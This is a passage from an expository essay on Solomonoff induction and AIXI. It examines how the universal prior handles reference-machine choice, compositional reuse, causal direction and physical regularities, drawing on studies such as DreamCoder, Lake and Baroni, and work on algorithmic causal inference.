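Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, proposes to let physics settle the matter. He defines the complexity of a message x as the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it:

$$C_V(x) = \min\{V(M) : M \text{ emits } x\}$$

The probability of a machine then falls exponentially with its volume. A device like U_bad needs physical space to store its million bits. Özkural thinks this answers critics who construct strange machines by shuffling the order of programs, because implementing an elaborate shuffle would require physical resources.

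His proposal gives a reason to reject U_bad that does not depend on anyone's taste in programming languages, but it still leaves some choices open. Özkural suggests six alternatives to volume, based on the energy or action (energy multiplied by time) needed to run or build the machine, and the probability formula has a parameter that sets how quickly a machine's probability falls as its size grows. He also acknowledges that physics has no complete description of computation at the lowest level of the universe, and that learning about larger things would be infeasible without extra knowledge about them. A volume measure might allow short descriptions of particles but require long descriptions of sentences.

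### Adding knowledge

We could deliberately choose a reference machine that contains what we know, instead of looking for a neutral one. In *Algorithmic Probability*, Solomonoff discusses subjectivity as a property of his method. According to Özkural, Solomonoff had found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, and he regarded subjectivity as desirable and necessary.

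The physics simulator shows why this is attractive. Adding it to the machine shortens programs by up to 9,999 bits if the world is suitable, and lengthens them by one bit if the simulator turns out to be useless. Short codes are limited, because the weights of all programs must add up to no more than 1, but there is room for many biases. A machine could give 10-bit codes to 1,023 biases and use the remaining 10-bit code to imitate a plain machine. Each bias would then take 10 bits to specify and everything else would become 10 bits longer, but the main difficulty is that someone has to write the 1,023 programs.

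The two methods that Rathmanner and Hutter describe keep the machine plain and supply the knowledge separately. The difference from a loaded machine is mostly one of bookkeeping. Özkural points out that a loaded machine U₁ is equivalent to a plain machine U with a memory bank M:

$$P_{U_1}(x) = P_U(x \mid M)$$

One advantage of keeping the memory bank separate is that other people can inspect it and ask whether its contents are true. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine putting all scientific knowledge in front of the data. They say the combined string would be so long that the choice of machine would hardly affect the predictions.

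That is plausible for two ordinary machines, but stored knowledge does not correct a machine that favors grue-like programs. Such a machine can give its shortest code to a program that follows known science until tomorrow and then departs from it. The stored knowledge fits this program as well as the normal one, so it does not change the relative weights the machine gave them at the start.

### Keeping only what holds on every machine

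McQueen and Müller take a stricter approach in discussing Algorithmic Idealism, a theory in which a universal prior determines what an observer will experience next. They count a statement as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine. One such prediction is that the probability of another 1 approaches certainty as a run of 1s gets longer. Anyone using the theory must also fix the machine in advance and not change it as more data arrives.

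This rule removes everything arbitrary, but it also leaves little to say about small amounts of data. After ten 1s, some machines predict a 1 and others predict a 0. McQueen and Müller compare this to physicists' use of approximations that work when some quantity is "small", with no exact definition of how small it has to be.

The rule also affects both sides of the dispute about missing biases. The claim that the universal prior gives little weight to physical structure is true on some machines and false on others, and so is the opposite claim. The loss bound holds on every machine, though the value of K(B) in it depends on the machine. If a critic and a defender both followed the rule, they would have nothing left to disagree about, but neither could explain how anyone learns quickly.

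### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot use both of their standard replies, one to the worry about the choice of reference machine and the other to the worry about computability.

The first reply is that universal priors eventually agree. Each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so (once we rescale them to be proper probabilities) they agree about which events have probability zero. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then applies. Writing P and Q for the two priors, A for any event and xₙ for the first n bits of data,

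$$\sup_A\,|P(A\mid x_n) - Q(A\mid x_n)| \to 0$$

as n grows. The left side is the largest disagreement between the two priors about anything that might happen. Each prior gives probability 1 to its shrinking to zero, although there are exceptional sequences on which two universal priors never come to agree. The theorem sets no deadline, so it does not help with the eleventh bit after ten 0s.

The second reply is that computable methods can approximate the prior even though no computer can calculate it. But Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument shows that any computable probability distribution gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Different approximations may exclude different sequences, and then the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer guarantees agreement between them. Neth illustrates the failure with two simple distributions. One treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and the other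 gives probability 1 to every bit being 0. If the data consists of 0s forever, the probability of the next 0 will always be one half under the first distribution and 1 under the second.

The guarantee of eventual agreement covers only priors that nobody can use, so a defender who relies on approximations can't appeal to it. Under an approximation, a gruesome reference machine might lead to predictions that differ forever from those of other machines.

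One possible solution is to accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. Neth replies that they would then all exclude some of the same computable patterns from the start, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. Another possible answer is that the approximations are only tools for reporting a learner's true, uncomputable probabilities. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have such probabilities, since it seems able to represent and act on only computable ones.

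A more modest reply is to average the approximations. If p and q are both computable, so is (p + q)/2, and its total log loss exceeds that of either by at most one bit. Averaging a thousand approximations adds at most about 10 bits to the loss of the best one. This removes most of the practical danger from any particular disagreement, but someone still has to choose which approximations to include.

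The dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants a universal prior that doesn't express a person's own assumptions about the world. Neth notes that it creates no new difficulty for subjective Bayesians, who already think that a prior expresses such assumptions.

### Who supplies the bias

Sterkenburg points out that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction if we choose the machine and the limits on computation to suit it. He adds that arguments for a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias. This seems right. If a defender responds to every missing bias by choosing a machine that has it, the theory is compatible with any bias and explains none of them, since the person who picks the machine supplies the bias.

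The theory still provides a common unit for comparing biases, and it shows that a learner can add a good one with little loss even when unsure of it. It also limits the damage a poor choice of machine can do to a pure predictor, though an agent such as AIXI may never see the data that would correct that choice. The theory does not specify which biases to add.

The claim that the universal prior lacks a particular bias is therefore neither true nor false until someone names a reference machine. To test it fairly, we can choose an ordinary programming language before looking at the bias, write the shortest program we can find that encodes the bias, and count the bits. If the program takes a million bits, switching to another ordinary language is unlikely to change the conclusion, but if it takes 300, the choice of language could account for all of them.

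## Checking for compositional structure

Most programming languages let a programmer write a function once and then call it by name. If the reference machine is one of these languages, its programs can already describe reusable parts in few bits. We can therefore count bits to check the claim that AIXI discards compositional structure.

### What reuse saves

Suppose some data contains the same complicated pattern 20 times, and the code that produces the pattern is 300 bits long. A program that repeats the code every time uses 20 × 300 = 6,000 bits. A program that defines the code once and calls it with a 10-bit name uses 300 + 20 × 10 = 500 bits. The universal prior therefore gives the second program about 2⁵⁵⁰⁰ times as much weight as the first.

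For a part of L bits that appears n times, with calls of c bits, the definition saves space when

$$L + nc < nL$$

With these numbers, defining a function takes 310 bits instead of 300 if it is used once, but 320 bits instead of 600 if it is used twice. A reference machine without functions would first need a routine for storing and calling code. A routine of a few hundred bits could cancel the saving from two uses, but not the saving from 20.

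Reuse also affects predictions about new combinations. Suppose a library of 20 such parts shortens the description of the data so far, and five of them then appear together for the first time. The new combination takes about 50 bits to write as calls to the library, while a learner that treated it as entirely new material would need 1,500. Researchers call the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts compositional generalisation, and the universal prior has it whenever a library shortens the description of the data.

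Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, turn this kind of accounting into a definition. They take the shortest description of a string x and separate it into a model, which works like a library of reusable parts, and the remaining instructions for building x. They then divide x into two pieces, a and b, and find the best model of each piece separately. The new compositional structure in the whole is

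$$C(a,b \to x) = K(m_x \mid m_a, m_b)$$

C is the number of bits needed to describe the library of the whole to someone who already has the libraries of the pieces. If each piece contains our 300-bit part once, neither piece's library includes it, because one use does not justify a definition. The whole uses it twice, so the library of the whole includes it, and C is about 300 bits. If the pieces have nothing in common, C is close to zero, because the joint library is the two separate libraries put together. C is also close to zero if b only reuses what is already in the library of a.

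A preference for short programs differs from a preference for composition. Elmoznino and colleagues used simulated evolution to produce strings of 128 symbols, rewarding some for new structure at every scale and others for the total size of their library of rules. The strings with the largest libraries had more and longer rules, but those evolved for composition had more levels of rules built from other rules. The universal prior favours this nesting only where it makes a program shorter. That seems reasonable for a general learner, since expecting nested parts would waste bits on data that has none.

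Nobody can compute C exactly, and its value depends on where one divides the object. Elmoznino and colleagues leave open how to find an object's natural divisions.

### Fifty separate tasks

How much reuse shortens the program also depends on whether the learner treats its tasks as a single body of data. Suppose it faces 50 tasks, each of which uses the 300-bit part once. If it runs Solomonoff induction on all of them as one sequence, the part takes 300 + 50 × 10 = 800 bits. If it starts afresh on each task, the part takes up to 50 × 300 = 15,000 bits. A learner that starts afresh on a 200-bit task would probably never use the part, because storing the answer directly would take fewer bits.

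Under the theory, a learner does not have to learn each task from scratch. It can join the tasks together or use Young's hierarchical method, and either way the description length of a shared part counts roughly once.

Young's remaining reservation is that both ordinary Solomonoff induction and his own method are "monolithic", meaning that they consider whole programs separately and compare them only by their outputs. He suggests that a practical version could merge programs that make the same predictions and model the differences between similar ones separately. It could also break computations into reusable parts and build new programs instead of including every program from the start.

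Most of these changes would not improve the ideal predictions. The universal prior already adds together the weights of programs with the same output, and it includes every program that anyone could assemble from parts. When the data eliminates one program, the prior therefore already contains its replacement. Real learners don't have a complete list of programs to draw on. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff observes that scientists typically make new theories by taking failed ones apart and reusing the pieces. The universal prior includes the resulting theories but doesn't describe how to construct them.

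### Learners that build libraries

Solomonoff wanted a practical machine to use what it learns from one problem on the next. For a set of 100 problems, he says the best solution would be one short code for all of them, but finding it could take a long time. A faster approach is to solve one problem on reference machine M, change M into a new machine M′ that incorporates what the solution revealed, and use M′ for the next problem.

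In his design, the machine writes candidate solutions in a language such as Lisp. At first, each of the k options at a given point in a program has probability 1/k. As the machine solves problems, it gives more probability to functions that proved useful. It does this by compressing its earlier solutions and using the regularities it finds to predict the next one. If compression halves the length of a solution's code, the solution's probability rises to the square root of what it was, for example from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻⁸.

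Solomonoff thought that recognising useful subfunctions, and the contexts they belong in, was easy to specify in theory but hard to do quickly. He relied partly on a teacher. In one of his methods, the teacher takes a hard problem they can already solve, divides the solution into simpler functions, and sets an easier problem for each. The machine then gets the problems in order from easy to hard. A machine that learns this way gets much of its decomposition from the teacher.

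*Gigamachine* (Özkural, 2017) describes a partial implementation that uses the Scheme programming language as its reference machine. It is designed to reuse earlier solutions and find frequent subprograms. An earlier paper, *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011), reports that incremental learning helped enough to deserve the status of "an additional AI axiom".

DreamCoder, a system that solves problems by writing programs, goes further in finding its own parts. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a cycle with three phases:

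- In the wake phase, the system searches for programs that solve its current tasks. A neural network suggests which functions to try.
- In the abstraction phase, it rewrites its solutions to expose what they have in common, and adds useful common pieces to its library.
- In the dreaming phase, it makes up new tasks by running random programs from the library, and trains the network on solutions to these and to real tasks.

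The abstraction phase looks for the library L that minimises

$$-\log P(L) + \sum_x \min_{\rho}\,[-\log P(x\mid\rho)\,P(\rho\mid L)]$$

Here x is a task and ρ is any allowed rewriting of the program that solved it. The expression adds the library's length to the length of the solutions written with it, as in the comparison between 500 and 6,000 bits.

Rewriting is necessary because shared parts may not look alike at first. One early solution doubles every number in a list, and another subtracts one from every number. After rewriting, both contain a function that applies some operation to each item, which programmers call "map". Ellis and colleagues show DreamCoder discovering this function from more basic instructions. The two short programs had about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings, so the system had to store them compactly and limit how far a rewriting could depart from the original.

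On list problems, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used this to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort the list. Its sorting program needed five function calls, compared with 32 in the original language. Given ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7 per cent of 108 text-editing problems before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards. Given numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it learned 93 per cent of them after eight cycles, building vector operations in the process.

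In another test, DreamCoder started with a small part of the 1959 version of Lisp and a general form of recursion (letting a function call itself). After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and built a library of standard list functions. Ellis and colleagues also tried versions without the abstraction or dreaming phase. On drawing and tower-building tasks, none of the alternatives solved more than 60 per cent of the held-out problems, while the full system solved nearly all of them.

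These results support defenders of the universal prior on one point, that a general language and a preference for short descriptions can produce specialised parts that nobody built in. But DreamCoder also needed a network to guide its search, a limit on rewriting and related tasks that its designers chose.

People seem to choose parts differently. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski et al., 2026) asked 60 people to build patterns on a 10 × 10 grid by combining simple shapes. Participants could save anything they made as a "helper" for later use. For half of them, each pattern extended an earlier one. The other half saw patterns in groups of four, and each group combined a hidden shape with another shape in four different ways. The helpers they saved reflected what future patterns were likely to need. DreamCoder's usual rule, which picks the parts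 that best shorten past solutions, did not reproduce this behaviour.

The universal prior is closer to the people here than to DreamCoder. If it is applied to the tasks as one sequence, it gives weight to programs that generate it, including those that apply the same four operations to a new hidden shape each time. It would therefore predict which shape was about to become useful, if anyone could compute its predictions.

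### Learning an invented language

There may also be too little data to justify a library. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave 25 people 14 example instructions in an invented language and asked them to carry out 10 new ones by arranging coloured circles. Some words named colours, such as "dax" for red and "lug" for blue. Others were functions. "Dax fep" meant three reds, and "dax kiki lug" meant blue then red, because "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it. Participants gave exactly the answer the rules required 80.7 per cent of the time, and 72.5 per cent of the time when that answer was longer than any they had seen.

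The universal prior might do much worse on a plain reference machine. Participants chose from six colours, so each circle carries about 2.6 bits of information. If the 14 example answers had three circles each, they would carry about 110 bits. A program with rules for all seven words would have to be shorter than this to outweigh one that treated the answers as arbitrary. The participants already knew a language in which words modify other words.

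Their mistakes also followed patterns. Almost a quarter of the errors came from translating each word into exactly one circle. In a separate experiment, Lake and Baroni asked 29 people to guess the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Seventeen people used one circle per word, kept the order of the words and gave every instruction a different meaning.

Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, on 100,000 practice episodes, each with a different randomly generated set of rules. They added no special machinery for composition. After training, they gave the network the test that people had taken, without adjusting it further. It answered correctly 82.4 per cent of the time, and 77.8 per cent on questions with longer answers. Its errors resembled people's too, but this is weaker evidence, because the training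 had included human-like errors at about the rates seen in the experiment.

The same approach helped on SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands into actions. In one part, the network sees the verb "jump" once by itself and then has to use it in longer commands. With ordinary training its error rate was 99.27 per cent, and practice on many related tasks reduced this to 0.22 per cent. But the network got every answer wrong when it had to produce longer outputs than it had trained on, and it failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test.

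A learner can therefore acquire a strong compositional bias from earlier tasks, which is also how the universal prior would acquire one. The bias covered only the kinds of composition in the practice episodes.

### When a rule is broken

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, use the universal prior to explain compositional generalisation. They trained five kinds of network on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. In one language, all the a's must come before the b's, and there must be equal numbers of each. The prompt "bbaab" breaks the rule about order, but adding an "a" makes the numbers equal. A network extrapolates the rule about numbers if it completes such prompts with equal numbers of a's and b's.

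Apart from a simple linear model, all the networks learned this language perfectly and had almost the same error on ordinary test data. Their results on the broken prompts were very different:

| Network | Made the numbers equal after a broken prompt |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 66% |
| xLSTM | 44% |
| LSTM | 38% |
| Mamba | 30% |
| Random choice | 15% |

The LSTM and its newer version, the xLSTM, read a string one symbol at a time while updating a memory. Mamba, a more recent design, also keeps a running summary. These three networks and the transformer fit the training data equally well, so the differences between them come from their inductive biases. No network was best at everything. In a language where b's come before an even number of a's, the LSTM extrapolated the even-number rule every time, while the transformer did so only 7 per cent of the time and had trouble even with ordinary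 prompts.

To say what an ideal learner should do, Mészáros and colleagues adapt Solomonoff induction. They weight each computable rule pᵢ for continuing prompts by 2 to the power −K(pᵢ), update the weights on the training data D, and then predict the next symbol after a prompt:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt},D)=\sum_i w(p_i\mid D)\,p_i(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})$$

The prompt does not change the weights. Two rules can therefore agree on all possible training data and differ only on prompts that never occur in it. More training data will never separate such rules. Ordinary Solomonoff induction eventually makes up for a poor choice of starting weights, but here the starting weights can matter however much training data there is.

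Mészáros and colleagues found that the transformer first learned to put a's before b's and only later learned to use equal numbers of each. They interpret this as learning the simpler rule first, in line with a simplicity bias. They also conjecture, based on an informal argument, that such a bias explains rule extrapolation.

The conjecture needs more support, because simplicity may not determine how to continue a broken prompt. One short program adds b's until there are at least as many b's as a's. Another adds whichever letter there are fewer of until the counts are equal. Both turn "aaab" into "aaabbb". Given "bbaab", however, the first stops at once because there are already more b's than a's, while the second adds an "a" and satisfies the rule. The two programs probably differ in length by only a few bits, so the choice of reference machine could decide which gets more weight.

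### Do neural networks find the parts?

More recent experiments show that a test can easily overstate compositional ability. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to apply sequences of simple functions, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, to strings of letters. Different sequences sometimes have the same overall effect, so a network can get the right answer for a new sequence just by recognising an effect it saw in training. When the test included only new effects, the accuracy of networks trained on final answers fell almost to zero.

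One of their datasets used six random tables, each replacing every letter of the alphabet with another. Each table takes about 88 bits to describe, so all six take about 530. The tables can be applied in 720 different orders, and storing a separate table for the overall effect of each order would take about 64,000 bits. The universal prior would therefore strongly favour learning the six tables themselves, a bias the transformers lacked in this case.

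*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that the accuracy of image networks dropped by 27 to 95 per cent on new combinations of familiar features. A larger dataset with more examples of the same combinations was not enough to fix this, but training on a wider variety of combinations improved the results.

Some networks learn reusable parts. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) examines how coding models represent what a program computes, the language it is in and the strategy it uses. In three language models and a recurrent network, researchers could change each of these separately and combine the changes, using adjustments derived only from other programming languages.

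### The difficulty of finding parts

On any ordinary reference machine, the universal prior has a compositional bias, provided there is enough data that defining reusable parts shortens the program overall. The prior lacks this bias when it is used separately on each small task, but a learner can avoid this problem by keeping its earlier data or by using Young's method.

The strongest form of the charge is that the universal prior ranks a program with a good library of parts far above one without, but provides no method for building the library. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that choosing even the single most useful helper for a set of finished programs is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. A real learner also has to find the programs first. DreamCoder's guided search and Solomonoff's graded lessons are both attempts to supply a method, and each adds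 assumptions about which parts are worth trying.

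## Checking for causal regularities

Predicting what we will see is different from predicting what will happen if we act. Suppose storms follow on 20 per cent of days, and a barometer's needle reads low before 90 per cent of storms and on 10 per cent of the other days. Seeing a low needle raises the chance of a storm from 20 to 69 per cent, but pushing the needle down by hand leaves it at 20. Researchers mark the difference by writing "do" in front of anything that a person sets:

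$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{low})=\frac{0.18}{0.26}\approx 0.69,\qquad P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{low}))=0.20$$

Two programs can make the same predictions about everything a passive observer sees but different predictions about what happens when someone pushes the needle. Program A first draws whether a storm is coming and then sets the needle. Program B first sets the needle, low on 26 per cent of days, and then makes a storm follow 69 per cent of low readings and about 3 per cent of high ones. Both give the same probability to any record of readings and storms. But if someone pushes the needle low, A predicts a 20 per cent chance of a storm and B predicts 69 per cent.

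Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) explain in *Causal Foundation Models* that no amount of observational data can separate such models without further assumptions. In their example, some European regions have many storks and high birth rates, and a model trained only to predict birth rates might recommend importing storks.

Solomonoff induction cannot avoid this problem either. With only passive observation, the ratio between the weights of A and B stays at its initial value, which their lengths determine.

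### Actions as inputs

AIXI can act as well as observe, because the programs in its rule take its actions as input. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) formally defines an environment as giving probabilities for observations and rewards under any sequence of actions, but not for the actions themselves. The environment's output can't depend on later actions. A and B respond differently to a push, so they are different environments for AIXI.

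If A is right, each push shifts the odds towards it by about 0.74 bits on average. Even if B's program were 100 bits shorter, AIXI would favour A after about 134 pushes, provided it chose to make them.

A sequence predictor that treats its own actions as more data can make serious mistakes. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show this in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A predictor trained on records of the expert correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

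Now the predictor has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random and adds this choice to its data. Since the expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there, the predictor becomes certain of winning. The correct probability is still one half:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{open 1})=\frac{\tfrac12\times 1}{\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0}=1,\qquad P(\text{prize in 1}\mid do(\text{open 1}))=\frac12$$

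Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. It can also persist despite contrary evidence. In another of their examples, an agent imitates an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

If the agent plays machine 3 and loses, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, should fall to a third of their previous value. But if the agent also counts its own choice as evidence, that choice multiplies the odds by six, so the odds double despite the loss. An agent that reasoned this way settled on a bad machine in two of three twenty-round runs. When Ortega and colleagues treated past choices as interventions, the agent was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

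The mistake depends on a hidden factor that influenced the recorded actions, here the expert's knowledge. If the agent can see where the prize is, the two calculations agree. Correcting the mistake also requires some causal knowledge, because if someone placed the prize in whichever box the agent chose, the choice would determine where the prize was.

AIXI avoids the delusion because its actions only select which probabilities apply, as is standard in reinforcement learning. Choosing an action does not make any environment more or less probable. Hutter's definition of the agent supplies this causal distinction, which the universal prior over sequences does not contain.

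In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a "joint AIXI" that applies the universal prior to actions and observations together, so a model gains weight by predicting what the agent does. They consider a very simple environment that just copies the agent's last action. AIXI's usual mixture learns this environment whatever the agent does, but for at least one sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct observations shrinks to zero.

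This result is limited because it relies on an adversary choosing actions that no computer could generate. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would choose such actions itself. They also show that joint AIXI can learn any deterministic environment if its predicted probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

AIXI's approach also has a drawback, since it places the agent outside the world it models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a different mixture for agents that are part of their environment.

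### Causes and mechanisms that share no information

Some researchers think that compression can reveal the direction of causation without any interventions. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, start with the information that two strings share:

$$I(x:y)=K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y)$$

Algorithmic mutual information is the number of bits we save by describing two strings together instead of separately. If it is large, one string probably influenced the other, or something else influenced both. If two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, we would usually suspect that they had communicated. But if the digits are the start of π, a short program prints them, so the two strings share little information and the match could plausibly be a coincidence.

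The algorithmic Markov condition extends this idea to several strings in a causal diagram. It holds that the shortest description of all the strings has the same length, up to a constant, as describing each one from its direct causes:

$$K(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\sum_j K(x_j\mid pa_j^*)+\text{constant}$$

Here pa*ⱼ is the shortest program for the direct causes of xⱼ. Given this program, xⱼ shares no further information with anything except its own effects.

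A second postulate applies the idea to mechanisms. P(X) is the distribution of a cause, and P(Y | X) is the mechanism that produces the effect. If the two arose independently, describing one should not help to describe the other. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) represents this by making each mechanism a node in the diagram with no causes of its own. If we factor the joint distribution in the wrong direction, P(Y) and P(X | Y) will usually share information, so separate descriptions of them will repeat some of it.

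Altitude and temperature are a standard test case for telling cause from effect. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) uses data from German weather stations at altitudes from 0 to 2,960 metres, where temperature falls by roughly one degree per 100 metres. Lifting a thermometer in a balloon would change its reading, but heating a place does not usually raise its altitude. Latitude also affects temperature, and Germany's mountains are in the south, but this should make high places warmer, and in the data they are colder.

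We can count the bits in a simplified version, using a calculation by Janzing and Schölkopf. Suppose half the stations are in valleys, where temperatures average 10 degrees, and half are on summits, where they average 0. Temperatures in both places follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Describing altitude first takes almost no bits, since the stations are split evenly. Describing the mechanism then takes three numbers: the midpoint μ between the two averages (5 degrees), the distance λ from the midpoint to each average (also 5 degrees) and the spread σ (2 degrees).

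In the other direction, the temperatures alone form a curve with two humps, which needs the same three numbers. The rule for guessing the altitude from the temperature y is

$$P(\text{valley}\mid y)=\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{\lambda(y-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A station at 6 degrees, for example, is in a valley with a probability of 92 per cent. This rule needs the midpoint again, and a slope that depends on the other two numbers. If each number takes 10 bits, the totals are:

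| Order of description | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude, then temperature | about 0 bits | 30 bits | 30 bits |
| Temperature, then altitude | 30 bits | 20 bits | 50 bits |

The repeated information makes the second order suspicious. If temperature caused altitude, the temperature distribution and the rule for altitude would have to match by coincidence. If the numbers in the rule were chosen independently of that distribution, the altitudes of the stations in each place would no longer form a simple bell curve.

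Janzing and Schölkopf prove that separate descriptions in one direction are at most about twice as long as in the other, so the difference in length here could not exceed about 30 bits, however many stations there were. Marx and Vreeken (2021) point out in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* that the difference can disappear. If altitude and the random variation in temperature both followed bell curves, and temperature fell in a straight line with altitude, the reverse mechanism would be just as simple.

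The postulate can also reject the right answer. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) gives an example in which an effect equals its cause plus noise, and the cause and the noise happen to have the same variance. The two descriptions share that number, so the postulate rules out the true direction. Schölkopf is an author of both papers.

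### Why the shortest program picks no direction

The difference between 30 and 50 bits appears only because we described the two parts separately. A program that has stored the three numbers for the temperature curve can calculate the slope from them, so it can describe everything in about 30 bits in either order.

This is an example of a general theorem called symmetry of information:

$$K(x)+K(y\mid x^*)=K(y)+K(x\mid y^*)+\text{constant}$$

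Here x* and y* are the shortest programs for x and y. Both sides equal the complexity of the pair, up to a constant, so the total length does not depend on which variable we describe first. The universal prior's weights depend on whole programs, and a program can reuse anything it has already computed. The total length therefore does not make the prior favor the causal direction.

Practical methods that infer causal direction from compression have to prevent this reuse. Marx and Vreeken show that if the two models are described separately, the average length of the description of the models and data together is

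$$K(P_X)+K(P_{Y\mid X})+H(P_{XY})$$

up to a constant. The last term measures the randomness in a pair of observations. It is the same in both directions, so only the lengths of the models matter. But if the description of the second model can use the data on the first variable, the difference between the directions may vanish. So it depends on a restriction that the researcher adds.

The shortest program also may not be divided along causal lines. Liang and colleagues compare two programs that compute the same function in two contexts. One stores a neural network once and refers back to it in the second context, while the other uses a single, more complicated network for both. Their outputs are identical, so testing predictions can't distinguish them. Liang and colleagues therefore define "algorithmic causality" as a property of the program we select, not of the data, but the universal prior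 doesn't select a program.

None of this makes passive predictions worse. It may not matter much to an agent either, because it only needs to know what its possible actions will do. Program A leaves out air pressure, which causes both the storm and the low reading, but still correctly predicts what pushing the needle will do.

### What a learner gains from interventions

A causal bias is most useful when one part of the world changes and the rest does not. Suppose we move to a flatter country where 90 per cent of stations are in valleys. Altitude still affects temperature in the same way, so a learner that stored this effect separately has to learn only one new number, the share of stations in valleys. A learner that stored the reverse rule, from temperature to altitude, has to change both that rule and its distribution of temperatures. For example, the probability that a station at 6 degrees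 is in a valley rises from 92 to 99 per cent.

With data from ten such countries, a program that stores the mechanism once needs 130 bits: 30 for the mechanism and 10 for each country's share of valleys. A program that describes every country separately in the reverse direction needs about 60 bits for each, or 600 in total. The universal prior therefore gives the first program about 2⁴⁷⁰ times as much weight as the second, and the first needs only about 10 more bits to describe an eleventh country. As with any reusable part, storing the mechanism once is favoured when there is enough data for reuse to shorten the program.

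Liang and colleagues prove similar results for restricted classes of machine. When there are many variables, a machine that stores its models as probability tables needs far less space to describe each mechanism separately than to put everything in one table. They also simulated ten environments with ten observations each, in which the cause had two, four or seven different distributions while the mechanism stayed the same. Choosing the best-fitting model usually recovered all the distributions, but sometimes produced too many. Minimising the total description length gave simpler models that shared distributions between environments. When there were seven distributions, this method used more of them as the amount of data grew.

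Interventions provide this kind of data. Hutter's original AIXI paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, proves dominance for environments that take actions as inputs. The loss bound for Solomonoff induction therefore also applies to AIXI's predictions about the results of its own actions, but not to predictions about actions it never tries.

Neural networks can apply what they learn from interventions to new problems. In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained a network on millions of simulated causal models. For each model, the network received a table of passive observations and had to predict the results of an intervention. They then tested it on more than 1,000 new simulated datasets without giving it the causal diagrams. It did about as well as methods given the true diagrams, and better than ordinary regression.

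The network approximates an average over causal models, much as Solomonoff induction averages over programs. Robertson and colleagues prove that their training method aims at the best possible approximation, but only for the distribution of causal models they chose to simulate. When observations don't determine the effect of an intervention, the network's predictions should reflect that uncertainty, and the tests suggest that they do.

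Two systems also try to recover the causal structure. The system in *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (2026) was trained on simulated data and outperformed earlier methods on real datasets. *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that the orderings its system found in real data closely matched expert knowledge. But the method's theoretical justification covers only models in which each effect is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

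Solomonoff induction could learn from the same simulations, with an extra loss of at most the simulator's length, and then apply what it learned to a table of passive observations. Without such experience, its predictions about a first push of the barometer depend on the lengths of programs like A and B. A stores the fractions 1/5, 9/10 and 1/10, while B stores 13/50, 9/13 and 1/37. This probably makes A shorter, but only by a few bits, so B could be shorter on a different reference machine.

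## Checking for physical regularities and other agents

Physical regularities can affect a program's length far more than the choice between the two barometer programs does. One short rule can apply at every place and moment, which may shorten the program by thousands or even millions of bits.

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) use this to explain why neural networks need so few parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Listing the answer to every combination of *n* yes-or-no inputs takes 2ⁿ bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe when *n* is over 260. Yet networks with thousands or millions of parameters can tell cats from dogs in pictures with a million pixels. The functions that people care about must therefore be a tiny minority of all possible functions, and Lin and colleagues think physics explains why.

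### From half a million numbers to three

In one of their examples, a microphone records the air pressure at *n* moments. We want a polynomial in these pressures that gives the surprise of any recording, in the sense of log loss. Without further assumptions, it could have infinitely many terms. Three assumptions shorten it:

| Assumption added | Numbers needed | With 1,000 moments |
|---|---|---|
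| Smoothness: no term multiplies more than two pressures | (n+1)(n+2)/2 | 501,501 |
| Locality: only neighbouring moments affect each other | 2n | 2,000 |
| Symmetry: the same rule holds at every moment | 3 | 3 |

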